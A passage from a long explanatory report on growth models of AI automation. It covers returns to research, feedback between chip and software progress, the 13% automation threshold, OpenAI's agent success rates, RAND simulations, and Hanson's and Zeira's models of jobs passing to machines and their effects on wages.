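Technology improves faster and faster if the exponent is positive, that is, if r is greater than 1 − β. The following example uses r = 1/3 (λ = 1 and d = 3) and technology that initially improves by 1.34% a year. It compares today's capital share of 0.33 with a share of 0.95, which is the value in Trammell and Korinek's model with land once machines can do all production work.

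| | Capital share 0.33 | Capital share 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| r must exceed | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Growth of output at the start | 2% | 27% |
| After output has doubled once | 1% | 48% |
| After it has doubled twice | 0.5% | 87% |
| After it has doubled three times | 0.25% | 157% |

In the left column, the growth rate halves each time output doubles. In the right column, it rises by 80% each time, and output would become infinite after about four and a half years. That date assumes that capital keeps pace with output, which would soon require investing more than the economy produces. With slower investment, output would still become infinite, but later.

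Machines would need only about 15% of the weight in research for this to happen, if capital's share in production is 0.95 and research takes a Cobb-Douglas form. If everything is automated and land plays no role, any positive r is enough.

Even with all work automated, growth could still start to slow if other inputs can't easily replace natural resources. This would happen only once natural resources' share of income had risen from below 5% to more than r, here one third.

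### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists estimate r for a field by dividing the growth of its technology by the growth of its research effort. The estimates differ by a factor of about 15.

| Field | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.32 | |
| US economy, without the fall in average researcher ability | 0.6 | |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI, computing needed to run models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
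| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Semiconductors | about 5 | |

The lowest figure comes from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which Trammell and Korinek use for the economy as a whole. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gets nearly the same value, with λ at 0.75 and d at 2.4. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu get a higher figure because they account for changes in who becomes a researcher. As the profession grew, new researchers were less able on average, so total research effort grew more slowly than the number of researchers. AI would avoid this problem, since a company can run many copies of its best model.

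Even with an r of 0.3, technology can improve quickly if research effort grows fast enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which AI multiplies the number of effective researchers by five every year for a decade. Technology ends up about 50 times better, an improvement that would take more than 300 years at the usual pace. The scenario assumes this growth in research effort, while Trammell and Korinek's conditions show whether the economy could sustain it from its own output.

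The semiconductor estimate compares growth in chip efficiency, which doubled about every 18 months, with growth in the research workforce, which was a fifth as fast. It attributes all of the efficiency gains to chip researchers, so the true r is lower if they also benefited from advances in other industries.

Software matters most for automated research because better software lets the same chips run more virtual researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects most of the software figures above and adds a new estimate of 1.07, barely above the threshold of one. The computing needed to run AI at a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at leading AI companies grow about 2.4-fold, and the estimate is the logarithm of the first rate divided by the logarithm of the second.

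The new estimate is less precise than it looks. Tadepalli combined four measures of efficiency, and the most relevant one, based on the price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, would give 1.36 on its own. The 0.83 for chess comes from Erdil and colleagues' 2024 work, but *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from Epoch AI, draws on the same work for a value of about 1.25 across several fields. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the 2024 work found that software returns might be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but that the evidence was not conclusive.

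Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human research tasks quickly enough, or the people doing them will hold back the rest. AI has recently become able to complete longer tasks, which suggests that this condition is easier to meet than the first. In simulations that vary all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of cases, and efficiency is the tighter limit in 80%. Tadepalli does not treat the 49% as a probability, because the data are noisy and describe past rather than current AI development.

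If r for AI software is above one, progress could become very fast. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and there were no other bottlenecks. They note that progress could be slower because experiments need chips, models need data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more.

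The need for chips may be the most serious of these, because the estimates of r count researchers and mostly leave out the computing that they use. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) derives conditions for an explosion with a fixed number of chips. The elasticity of substitution here is between computing for experiments and research labor:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion from software alone |
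|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × (weight of labor in research) > 1 |
| Below 1 | ideas must get easier to find as technology advances |

In the middle row, an r of 1.26 is enough only if labor's weight in research is at least 79%, and an r of 1.89 only if it is at least 53%. The condition in the last row is so strict that, if it held, a constant number of human researchers would already produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence as mixed. An explosion looks impossible if experiments need to grow along with the largest models, but researchers can already predict some results for large models from much smaller ones.

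Trammell and Korinek suggest another possible limit, which connects research to learning by doing. AI research may need information that only real economic activity generates, such as records of how people do their work. If so, millions of virtual researchers would run short of new information unless the economy grew. A high r for software also applies only to that field, and its effect on output depends on how much research in one field speeds up research in others.

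### Limits that more researchers can't remove

Two sets of values for λ and d can produce the same r but very different results. With λ at 0.75 and d at 2.4, ten times as many researchers immediately make technology improve 5.6 times as fast. With λ at 0.03 and d at 0.096, r is still 0.31, but ten times as many researchers raise the rate by only 7%. Trammell and Korinek point out that Bloom and colleagues' data identify only the ratio of λ to d, so the data can't be used to distinguish these cases.

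Some growth models take the low values to the extreme and let the rate of progress rise with the number of researchers only up to a fixed maximum, perhaps because each experiment has to wait for the results of the last one. Automated research would then bring the rate closer to that maximum but could not raise the maximum itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a milder version, in which growth depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers, so each doubling of researchers adds the same number of percentage points to growth.

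AI might raise such a maximum. Human researchers have separate brains and exchange information slowly, whereas a company can build a single larger AI system. Larger systems might also be able to consider combinations of ideas too complex for a person. Trammell and Korinek think that one can only speculate about how much this would help, and the record of human research offers little evidence.

Market incentives may also limit growth. In models of creative destruction, a firm invests in a better product because it expects to profit until a competitor replaces it. If developing a product costs as much as it earns in five years, firms will invest only if they expect to keep the market for at least that long. Ever faster innovation would shorten the time before they are replaced toward zero, so firms would stop investing before growth became explosive. Many of these models already assume that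 research needs only capital, as if AI had automated it, and still predict steady growth. In one model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, partly automating research even lowers growth. AI speeds up only one of two stages of innovation, which shortens the time firms can profit from the other and discourages them from investing in it.

This mechanism limits research that firms pay for out of temporary monopoly profits. It would have less effect on public research, or on a firm that kept its lead and replaced only its own products. It is also weaker if AI makes each innovation much cheaper relative to its profit, because a shorter monopoly would then cover the cost.

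New firms could also absorb the gains from research. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) discusses a model by Pietro Peretto in which a growing economy attracts new firms and spreads research ever more thinly across them, which keeps growth steady. Davidson doubts the model because it predicts that the number of firms will grow faster than the population, while many markets have become more concentrated. He also objects that the model implies output would become infinite if a law banned new firms.

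### The earlier case for explosive growth

Davidson's report based the case for explosive growth on economic history and growth theory. Growth of world output first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. A simple curve fitted to this history reaches infinite output by 2047. Davidson does not accept that forecast, because the curve depends on a feedback loop between output, population and ideas. That loop ended in rich countries around 1880, but AI workers could restore it.

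The historical evidence for the loop is mixed. Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 BCE. The larger a region's initial population, the more advanced its technology was in 1500, without exception. But figures for ancient output are very uncertain, and growth around the Industrial Revolution was faster than the loop alone would predict. A single large change at that time might also explain the record.

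Davidson put the probability of sufficiently advanced AI this century at more than 30%, and the probability that it would then cause explosive growth at more than one third. Together, these put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. Without such AI, Davidson expected growth to slow. The same semi-endogenous models predict this, because the number of researchers will grow more slowly as population growth declines.

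*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reduces the argument to a short calculation. If AI can do all work, output is A × K^β, where K includes the machine workers and technology, A, follows the semi-endogenous equation. Growth accelerates if r + β is greater than one, which is Trammell and Korinek's second condition in another form. With Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32 for r, β has to exceed 0.68. If returns are roughly constant, β is close to one and the condition is easily met.

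They also argue that growth could be explosive without any technical progress. In a model with constant returns and a constant price of machine workers, growth exceeds 30% a year if one machine worker costs less than:

$150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

At a saving rate of 20%, the limit on the cost of a machine worker is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate almost exactly that cost, assuming that AI software becomes as efficient as the human brain. If a machine worker cost $30,000, the economy would have to save 32% of its output. The calculation also assumes that equipment wears out at a rate far below 30% a year.

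### The knife-edge objection

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that both works rely on a knife-edge, a parameter that has to take one exact value. In the simplest model, output is proportional to capital raised to some power. If that power is exactly one, the economy can grow steadily forever. If it is slightly lower, growth from adding capital eventually stops, and if slightly higher, output becomes infinite. On this view, explosive growth follows trivially from the choice of model.

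However, a wide range of values satisfies Erdil and Besiroglu's condition because it is an inequality, but steady growth requires r + β to equal exactly 1 when population is constant and machines can do all work. Davidson similarly argues that most models of endogenous technology produce steady growth only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and that economists have found it hard to explain why it would have that value.

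The sharp divide also appears only in the very long run. With r = 0.32, λ = 1 and initial growth of 2% a year, if β is 0.66, just below the threshold, growth falls to 1.92% by the time output has doubled. If β is 0.70, just above the threshold, growth rises to 2.09% over the same doubling and takes about 750 years to reach 30%. As in Hanson's model of learning by doing, an economy near the threshold behaves much the same on either side of it. The prediction of explosive growth soon after automation comes from values of β near one, well above the threshold.

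The objection is more persuasive as a challenge to the estimate of r. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. An r of about one third already accounts for this difficulty, since it means that 5.3% annual growth in research effort improves technology by about 1.8% a year. But the estimate comes from a period when people did the research and their number grew slowly. The essay predicts that r would fall toward zero if AI multiplied research effort without a major technological breakthrough.

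In a fully automated economy where land has a 5% share of output, r would have to fall below 0.05 to stop acceleration. At r = 0.05, doubling the level of technology takes about a million times as much cumulative research as before, compared with eight times at r = 1/3. No data rule out such a fall, because no economy has ever expanded research that quickly.

The essay also gives a reason to doubt that technology grows exponentially, citing work by Thomas Philippon. He found that US productivity has risen by a roughly constant amount each year, rather than a constant percentage, and that this amount changed only once in 130 years, around 1930, after electricity had spread. If AI has a similar effect, the yearly amount would increase, so the growth rate would jump and then slowly decline. For example, if an economy's yearly gain equals 2% of its present output and AI makes that gain five times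 larger, the economy would grow by 10% at first but by only 5% ten years later.

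## Research in one field that speeds research in others

Estimates of r describe one field at a time, but progress in one field can speed up research in another. Better chips can run more AI systems, and better AI can help design chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) build such links into a semi-endogenous growth model and derive the condition under which growth accelerates without limit. They call any such growth "explosive", whatever its speed. In their calibration, growth becomes explosive once AI takes over about 13% of the work people do today.

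### The innovation network

In an innovation network, every technology has its own research effort and its own r, and each can make research in the others more productive. With two technologies that grow at the rates g₁ and g₂, the steady path is:

g₁ = r₁ × (n₁ + m₁₁ g₁ + m₁₂ g₂)

g₂ = r₂ × (n₂ + m₂₁ g₁ + m₂₂ g₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the growth rates of human research effort in the two fields. The number m₁₂ is the percentage by which effective research effort in the first field rises when the second technology improves by 1%. If every m is zero, each technology grows at r times the growth rate of its human research effort, as in the ordinary semi-endogenous model.

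Multiplying r by m gives the strength of a link. A 1% improvement in the second technology eventually improves the first by r₁m₁₂ percent. The first technology accelerates on its own if r₁m₁₁ is greater than one. If neither technology can do this alone, the pair still accelerates when:

(r₁m₁₂) × (r₂m₂₁) > (1 − r₁m₁₁) × (1 − r₂m₂₂)

The left side is the strength of the effect from one field to the other and back. The right side measures how far the two fields fall short by themselves. For a larger network, the test is whether the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths is above one. Each full round of effects eventually multiplies an improvement by this eigenvalue.

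Suppose the number of chips is fixed, r is 1.2 for AI software and 5 for chips, and AI does half of the research tasks in software and a tenth in chip design. A 1% improvement in either technology lets the same chips run 1% more AI researchers, which raises research effort by 0.5% in software and 0.1% in chip design. Software therefore improves by 0.6% (1.2 × 0.5) and chips by 0.5% (5 × 0.1). The condition holds, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 is more than 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.

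| Extra AI researchers | Only software improves | Only chips improve | Both improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial increase | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| After one round | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| After two rounds | 0.36% | 0.25% | 1.21% |
| After three rounds | 0.22% | 0.13% | 1.33% |
| Sum of all rounds | 2.5% | 2% | no limit |

### The technological loop and the economic loop

In this example, the number of AI researchers grows only because technology improves. Davidson and colleagues call this the technological loop. They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. AI companies can buy more chips when the economy is larger, even if chips and software don't improve.

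A simplified model with four kinds of work shows how the loops combine. AI does a share of the human tasks in each: f_Y in producing goods and services, f_A in general research, f_S in software research and f_H in chip research. The amount of AI labor is software efficiency times computing per dollar times spending on chips, and that spending rises in proportion to output.

Suppose that AI labor increases by 1%. It then has these effects:

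- Production has f_Y percent more labor, and output rises by the same percentage once the economy has built the equipment to match.
- General technology improves by f_A × r_A percent. This raises output by f_A × r_A/α percent, because better technology also leads to more capital.
- Software improves by f_S × r_S percent.
- Chips improve by f_H × r_H percent.

Each of these adds to AI labor in the next round. Growth accelerates if they add more than the original 1%:

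f_Y + f_A × r_A/α + f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H > 1

The first two terms are the economic loop and the last two are the technological loop. Neither has to exceed one by itself.

Research gets harder as technology improves, but automation lets the better technology supply some of the extra effort. With an r of 5, chip research needs 15% more effort to keep up its pace after chips become twice as good. But the better chips can also run twice as many AI researchers. If AI does a fifth of the research tasks, this raises total research effort by the 15% needed. With an r of 1, software research needs twice the effort after software becomes twice as good, so the technological loop within software can keep up the pace only if AI does all the research.

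### The 13% threshold

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that the condition depends only on labor's current share of income, the returns to research in each technology and the share of tasks that AI takes over. They take their estimates of the returns from the study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues and from a 2024 study of progress in language models by Anson Ho and colleagues.

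Round values reproduce their result. With α at 0.6 and r at 0.32 for general technology, 1 for software and 5 for chips, the simplified condition gives:

| Where AI takes over tasks | Weight in the condition | Share of tasks needed if AI works only there |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 | 100% |
| General research | 0.53 | not enough even at 100% |
| Software research | 1 | 100% |
| Chip research | 5 | 20% |
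| All four equally | 7.53 | 13% |

The 13% refers to tasks people do now, in every sector, including research, and excludes tasks machines took over long ago. In a Cobb-Douglas model, a task's importance equals its share of labor costs, so 13% of tasks means work that now earns 13% of all wages. AI has to do this work without human help, and companies must be able to add as much AI labor as they can pay for.

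Chip research accounts for two thirds of the total weight, so the threshold depends mainly on the estimate of r for chips, which may be too high. The threshold would be 20% if r for chips were 2.5, and 28% if it were 1. Raising r for software from 1 to 1.89, the estimate for language models, lowers the threshold only to 12%. According to the column, automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in production. The ratio is five in the simplified condition, and raising it to ten would lower the threshold to 8%.

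Growth also increases below the threshold. If AI does the same share f of tasks everywhere, and the human workforce and research staff grow at equal rates, AI multiplies the steady growth rate by:

(1 − f) / (1 − 7.53f)

| Share of tasks done by AI | Growth compared with no AI | Growth if it was 2% before |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 times | 3% |
| 7% | 2 times | 4% |
| 10% | 3.6 times | 7% |
| 12% | 9 times | 18% |
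| 12.5% | 15 times | 30% |

In Davidson and colleagues' own calibration, the growth rate doubles at about 8% automation. Automation has a small effect on growth at first, but the effect then rises steeply because each round of feedback adds to the next. In the long run, growth of 30% a year requires almost as much automation as growth without limit.

However, growth just past the threshold accelerates slowly, as in Hanson's model of learning by doing. At 14% automation, each round of feedback is only about 5% larger than the one before. Davidson and colleagues note that a singularity could be many decades away.

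A simulation based on recent trends in AI progress gives a much earlier date. In the simulation, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. In the simplified condition, software contributes 1 and the other sectors add 0.33. The 5% matters because software research alone would be exactly at the threshold. With it, growth accelerates as long as r for software is above 0.67, which is lower than most estimates. The simulation leaves out bottlenecks.

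### Automation that has to keep pace

The thresholds are this low partly because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. In that case, 1% more AI labor raises research effort by a fixed percentage, no matter how much AI labor there already is. If AI does 20% of the tasks in chip research, a hundredfold increase in AI labor multiplies research effort by 2.5, and another hundredfold increase multiplies it by 2.5 again.

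With an elasticity below one, the tasks left to people limit how much AI labor can raise research effort. At σ = 0.5, the same hundredfold increase in AI labor raises research effort by just under 25%, and even unlimited AI labor could not raise it by more than 25%. AI labor becomes so plentiful that adding more hardly helps, and the feedback fades, which Davidson and colleagues call "endogenous dampening." Automating a fixed 13% of tasks would then raise growth only temporarily.

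They also find that growth can still accelerate if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The next table shows how quickly that might be. It assumes σ = 0.5, a constant number of human researchers, and AI that starts with 20% of the tasks and does as much work on each as people do on each of theirs. AI's weight is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI labor rises by 1%.

| AI labor compared with the start | AI's weight if it stays at 20% of tasks | Share of tasks that keeps its weight at 20% |
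|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 times | 11% | 26% |
| 10 times | 2.4% | 44% |
| 100 times | 0.25% | 71% |
| 1,000 times | 0.02% | 89% |

The column cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. If AI labor in research grew at that rate, AI's share of tasks would have to rise from 20% to 44% in about two years and to 71% in about four. Somewhat slower automation might be enough, since assigning a task to plentiful AI labor also raises research effort directly. Automation would have to be faster if software became more efficient, because AI labor would then grow faster than the stock of chips.

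When tasks are complementary, there is no single percentage of tasks automated at which growth starts to accelerate. How quickly tasks are automated matters as much as how many are, and the last tasks left to people matter most.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI measures how often its AI agents complete research tasks without help. The November edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

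These are success rates on the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, whereas the threshold is a share of all the work that people do. If researchers delegated a quarter of their work and agents completed 46% of that quarter, AI would be doing about 12% of the work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the increase in success rates may come from changes in what researchers delegate.

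At a 46% success rate, people also still have to spend time on these tasks, checking the results and redoing the failures. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covered the preceding six months. The growth model, by contrast, assumes that people spend no time on a task once AI takes it over.

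Agents' success varies widely with the kind of work. They completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Very little of what agents produced between January and August was high-level planning. Researchers who worked on the main stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with an agent. Choosing what to work on could become a weak link if agents keep improving faster at everything else.

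The figures also cover only one company's work on AI. Even if AI did 46% of all software research, this would contribute 0.46 to the simplified condition, and AI would still have to do about 8% of the tasks in production, general research and chip research.

Spending is a closer measure of AI's share of tasks in the model, because with an elasticity of one, that share equals AI's share of what an employer pays for human and AI labor together. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, or $4,000 per working day, AI's share would be about 38%. This is probably too high, because list prices may be well above OpenAI's costs, and researchers may use agents more freely than they would if they had to pay for them. The amount also rose by 62% in a single month, and AI's share of the useful work can hardly have changed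 that fast.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount, which implies that 60 people with agents are about as useful as 100 without them. That would be a large gain, but the answer doesn't show how much larger the gain would be with ten times as many agents. In Benjamin Jones (2025), how much AI speeds up a research field depends on its share of tasks, how productive it is at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. OpenAI's success rates are evidence mainly about AI's productivity, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks.

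### RAND's Agent World and Tool World

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) uses a model from the research organization RAND to compare two extreme futures for an advanced economy. In Tool World, AI makes human researchers more productive but never works alone. In Agent World, AI agents can replace people in both production and research, and their number depends on how much computing capacity the economy has built. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, varying the uncertain inputs.

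| Yearly growth, 2025–2045 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

Agents in Agent World can do every task, so the economy is far beyond a threshold of 13%. Growth still averages well below 30% a year, mostly because agents are scarce at first. The most important input is the number of agents that a unit of computing can run, which Sytsma varies by a factor of a thousand. The share of output invested in computing, which ranges from 0.3% to 10%, also matters a great deal. AI that can do all work may therefore affect growth only modestly for years if it needs a lot of hardware.

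Sytsma also compares simulations by the share of agents in the research workforce. Growth is only slightly faster than in Tool World when this share is below 25%, but much faster when it is above 90%. Different parts of Sytsma's report give the advantage by 2045 as more than 15, at least 25 or more than 30 percentage points a year. Sytsma concludes that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits.

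This is compatible with the 13% threshold because the two percentages measure different things. Sytsma's is the share of workers who are AI agents, and any agent can do any research task. If an agent is as productive as a person and the number of people is constant, research effort doubles by the time agents make up half of the workforce. It reaches ten times its original level at 90% and a hundred times at 99%, so most of the increase happens after agents pass 90%. In Davidson and colleagues' model, the percentage is the share of tasks that AI can do, and AI can supply unlimited labor for those tasks.

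The comparison also can't isolate the effect of automated research. Agents dominate research in the simulations that have the most agents, so they also do most of the production there. In the group above 90%, technology in 2045 improves only 1.4 times as fast as at the start, when it improved by about 0.9% a year. This suggests that most of the extra growth comes from more workers and capital rather than faster research. But the report also puts technology in this group at four times its initial level by 2045, which would require growth of about 7% a year. The simulations therefore don't show how much each contributes.

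## Jobs that pass to machines one by one

The 13% threshold takes the share of work that AI does as given. In Hanson's basic model, machines at first do no human jobs and then compete for all of them at once. In a later version in Hanson's paper, costs determine which jobs machines do. Machines start with the jobs in which people have the smallest advantage and take over harder ones as computers get cheaper.

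### The border between human and machine jobs

Hanson ranks all jobs on a scale from 0 to 1 by how much better people are at them than computers. In job θ (theta), one worker does as much as a(θ) computers, and a(θ) rises along the scale. Output depends on all jobs together:

ln Y = ln A + β ln K + (α + γ) × (average of ln f over all jobs)

f = a(θ) × (workers in the job) + (computers in the job)

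In the model, people and computers are perfect substitutes within a job but complements across jobs, because doing one job better makes the others more valuable. The model treats intelligent machines like any other computers, so one that keeps accounts and one that runs a company differ only in where their jobs fall on the scale.

Machines do every job below a border, b, and people do every job above it. With Hanson's earlier numbers, human labor and computers have a combined output share of 0.27, so the computer share γ is 0.27 × b and the human share α is 0.27 × (1 − b). The value of γ starts at 0.02, which means machines do about 7% of jobs at first.

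Every job has the same weight in output, so in a competitive market every job earns the same amount of income. Workers move from crowded jobs to emptier ones until each human job has H/(1 − b) of them, and in the same way each machine job ends up with M/b computers. A worker therefore earns (M/b) ÷ (H/(1 − b)) times as much as a computer. At the border, one worker and a(b) computers do the same work and must cost the same, so this ratio equals a(b):

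M/H = a(b) × b/(1 − b)

If machines do 25% of jobs, and a worker in a job at the border between human and machine work does as much work as four computers, the economy has 1.3 computers per worker. If machines do 75% of jobs and a worker at the border does as much work as 12 computers, the economy has 36 computers per worker.

### An error in the growth equation

Growth in this model follows from three steps. First, output grows with its inputs:

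g = g_A + β g_K + α g_H + γ g_M

The movement of the border adds nothing here. The job that passes from people to machines yields the same output either way, since a(b) × H/(1 − b) equals M/b.

Second, as in the basic model, ordinary capital grows as fast as output, and a computer's earnings fall at the same rate as its price. Each computer earns γY/M, so the number of computers grows at g − g_P plus the growth rate of γ.

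Third, computers gain exactly the output share that people lose. γ times its growth rate therefore equals −α times the growth rate of α. Substituting all this gives:

(1 − β − γ) g = g_A + α g_H − γ g_P − α × (growth of α)

This is the basic formula with shares that change over time, plus one new term. The term is positive while machines are taking over jobs, because α is falling and the newly automated jobs require extra computers.

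Hanson's printed equation also subtracts (α + γ) × (growth of a), where a is the human advantage in the border job. That term doesn't belong if the human advantage in each job stays fixed over time. Including it makes a large difference to calculated growth during the transition. In the next table, the human advantage is assumed to rise by the same percentage with each step along the scale, tripling between the job at 25% and the job at 75%.

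| Share of jobs that machines do | Growth if the border stood still | Growth with a moving border | Growth from the printed equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 17% | 1% |
| 50% | 16% | 27% | 8% |
| 75% | 27% | 38% | 18% |
| 100% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

Most of Hanson's conclusions still hold. Growth still reaches 45% once machines do every job, and the results for wages and the speed of the transition don't depend on the faulty term. However, Hanson is wrong that a rapid rise in *a* slows growth early on, and that the gap between growth before and after the transition can be even larger than in the basic model. In the corrected equation, a moving border can only add to growth, and growth approaches 45% from below. If people had the same advantage in every job, growth would jump to 45% at once, as it does in the basic model.

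These rates are based on a constant interest rate. But as in the basic model, it would have to rise a great deal, which would delay the increase in growth.

### How fast the border moves

Two equations for wages determine the speed of the transition. Human jobs earn a fraction of output that shrinks with 1 − b, and a worker at the border earns a(b) times as much as a computer. So:

Wage growth = growth of output per person + growth of (1 − b)

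Wage growth = g_P + growth of a(b)

Both must hold, so the growth rate of a(b)/(1 − b) equals the growth rate of output per person plus the rate at which computers get cheaper.

In Hanson's example, machines go from 25% to 75% of jobs. The human advantage at the border triples and people's share of jobs falls from 75% to 25%, so a(b)/(1 − b) has to rise ninefold. Computer prices halve every two years (a fall of 34.7% a year) and output per person grows by 22% a year. Together, these changes raise the ratio by 56.7% a year, continuously compounded, so the ninefold rise takes 3.9 years.

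Hanson assumes the 22%, but the corrected growth equation supports it. With that equation and Hanson's other numbers, output per person would grow by an average of 26% a year over this stretch, and the transition would take 3.6 years. The printed equation would give growth far too slow to match the example.

The threefold difference in human advantage is also only an illustration, and the transition is slower if jobs differ more:

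| Human advantage at 75% compared with 25% | Years, if output per person grows 22% a year | Years, if it grows 2.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| 10 times | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| 100 times | 10 | 15 |
| 1,000 times | 14 | 21 |

Three may be too low. In Hanson's economy before the transition, output per person grows by 2.8% a year. If the border hardly moves in that period, the human advantage at the border must rise by about 45% a year, or 1,800-fold over 20 years, to offset cheaper computers and higher wages. The jobs that computers have taken over so far would then differ enormously in difficulty, and nothing in the model explains why the remaining ones should be so similar. But even a thousandfold difference would stretch the transition to only a decade or two.

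Falling computer prices matter more here than growth in output per person. If computer prices stayed constant and output per person grew by 2% a year, the threefold example would take 110 years.

### When wages rise and when they fall

Wages rise as long as output per person grows faster than people's share of jobs shrinks. When machines do few jobs, automating one more barely changes people's share, and wages rise with output. When people do only 10% of jobs, automating another 1% of all jobs cuts their share by a tenth.

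In Hanson's four-year example, output per person rises 2.3-fold while people's share of jobs falls to a third, so wages end up 22% lower. Whether wages fall this early depends on how much jobs differ. The next table uses the corrected growth equation.

| Share of jobs that machines do | Wage growth, threefold difference | Wage growth, hundredfold difference |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −3% | +4% |
| 50% | −3% | +9% |
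| 75% | −10% | +11% |
| 90% | −21% | +1% |
| 95% | −27% | −10% |

In the last column, wage growth speeds up until machines do about three quarters of jobs, and wages start to fall only after machines do more than 90%. Rising wages during the first half of the transition would therefore be poor evidence of what will happen to wages at the end.

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) find that rich countries are still in the phase where automation raises wages. They show that, under constant returns, wages are highest at one particular labor share, which depends only on capital per worker. Labor's actual share is above that level in the United States and the 11 other industrialized countries they studied, so more automation should raise wages there. They attribute 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labor share. These findings support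 the early part of Hanson's account but can't test the later part, since none of these countries has passed the peak.

If people's advantage has an upper limit, a(b) eventually stops growing, and wages then fall as fast as computer prices. Wages can keep rising if the advantage grows without limit, and quickly enough, in the last jobs. Suppose it rises by a fixed percentage each time people's share of jobs halves. With Hanson's numbers, wages eventually grow if that percentage is above 74%. If the advantage doubles with each halving, wages grow by 4.4% a year forever, but output grows by 45% a year, so labor's share of output still goes to zero. If the advantage rises by only 41%, wages fall by 8.6% a year.

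Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a similar result in a model that ranks tasks by their complexity, for instance by how much computing a machine needs to do them. The level of complexity that machines can handle rises at a fixed rate. Wages may rise forever if there are enough very complex tasks, but they collapse if complexity has a maximum and machines reach it. The human brain's finite computing capacity is a reason to expect a maximum.

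In their model, wages also depend on how fast investment grows relative to automation. If machines suddenly take over a large block of tasks, such as most office work, displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks before the economy has built enough capital to make workers scarce again. Wages then collapse, even though many tasks still need people. Wages recover later if the remaining tasks are hard enough to automate. This temporary collapse cannot happen in Hanson's model, where people can build any amount of capital instantly.

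### Zeira's model of automation

Joseph Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), published in the year of Hanson's first draft, models a border much like Hanson's. In Zeira's model, new machines save labor but need more capital, so firms adopt them only in countries where productivity is high. Adoption raises productivity further in those countries, which helps to explain why gaps between rich and poor countries persist.

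Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give a simple version. Output is a Cobb-Douglas combination of many tasks. One unit of labor does one unit of a task, and once someone has automated the task, one unit of capital can do it instead. Adding up the tasks gives:

Y = A × K^(1 − α) × L^α

Here α is the combined weight of the tasks that people still do. With a constant workforce, the Solow formula gives a steady growth rate of g_A/α, so growth rises as machines take over more tasks, which lowers α. Hanson's equation reduces to the same formula if computers stop getting cheaper relative to other goods, the population is constant, the shares add up to one and the border between human and machine tasks doesn't move.

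The two models differ in why machines take over more tasks. In Zeira's model, firms automate when wages get high enough, and automation raises wages in the remaining tasks, which encourages more automation. *Machines as Engines of Growth* describes this as a feedback that can keep growth going. Hanson's border condition includes the same effect, but cheaper computers contribute more, accounting for 34.7 of the 56.7 percentage points in the four-year example.

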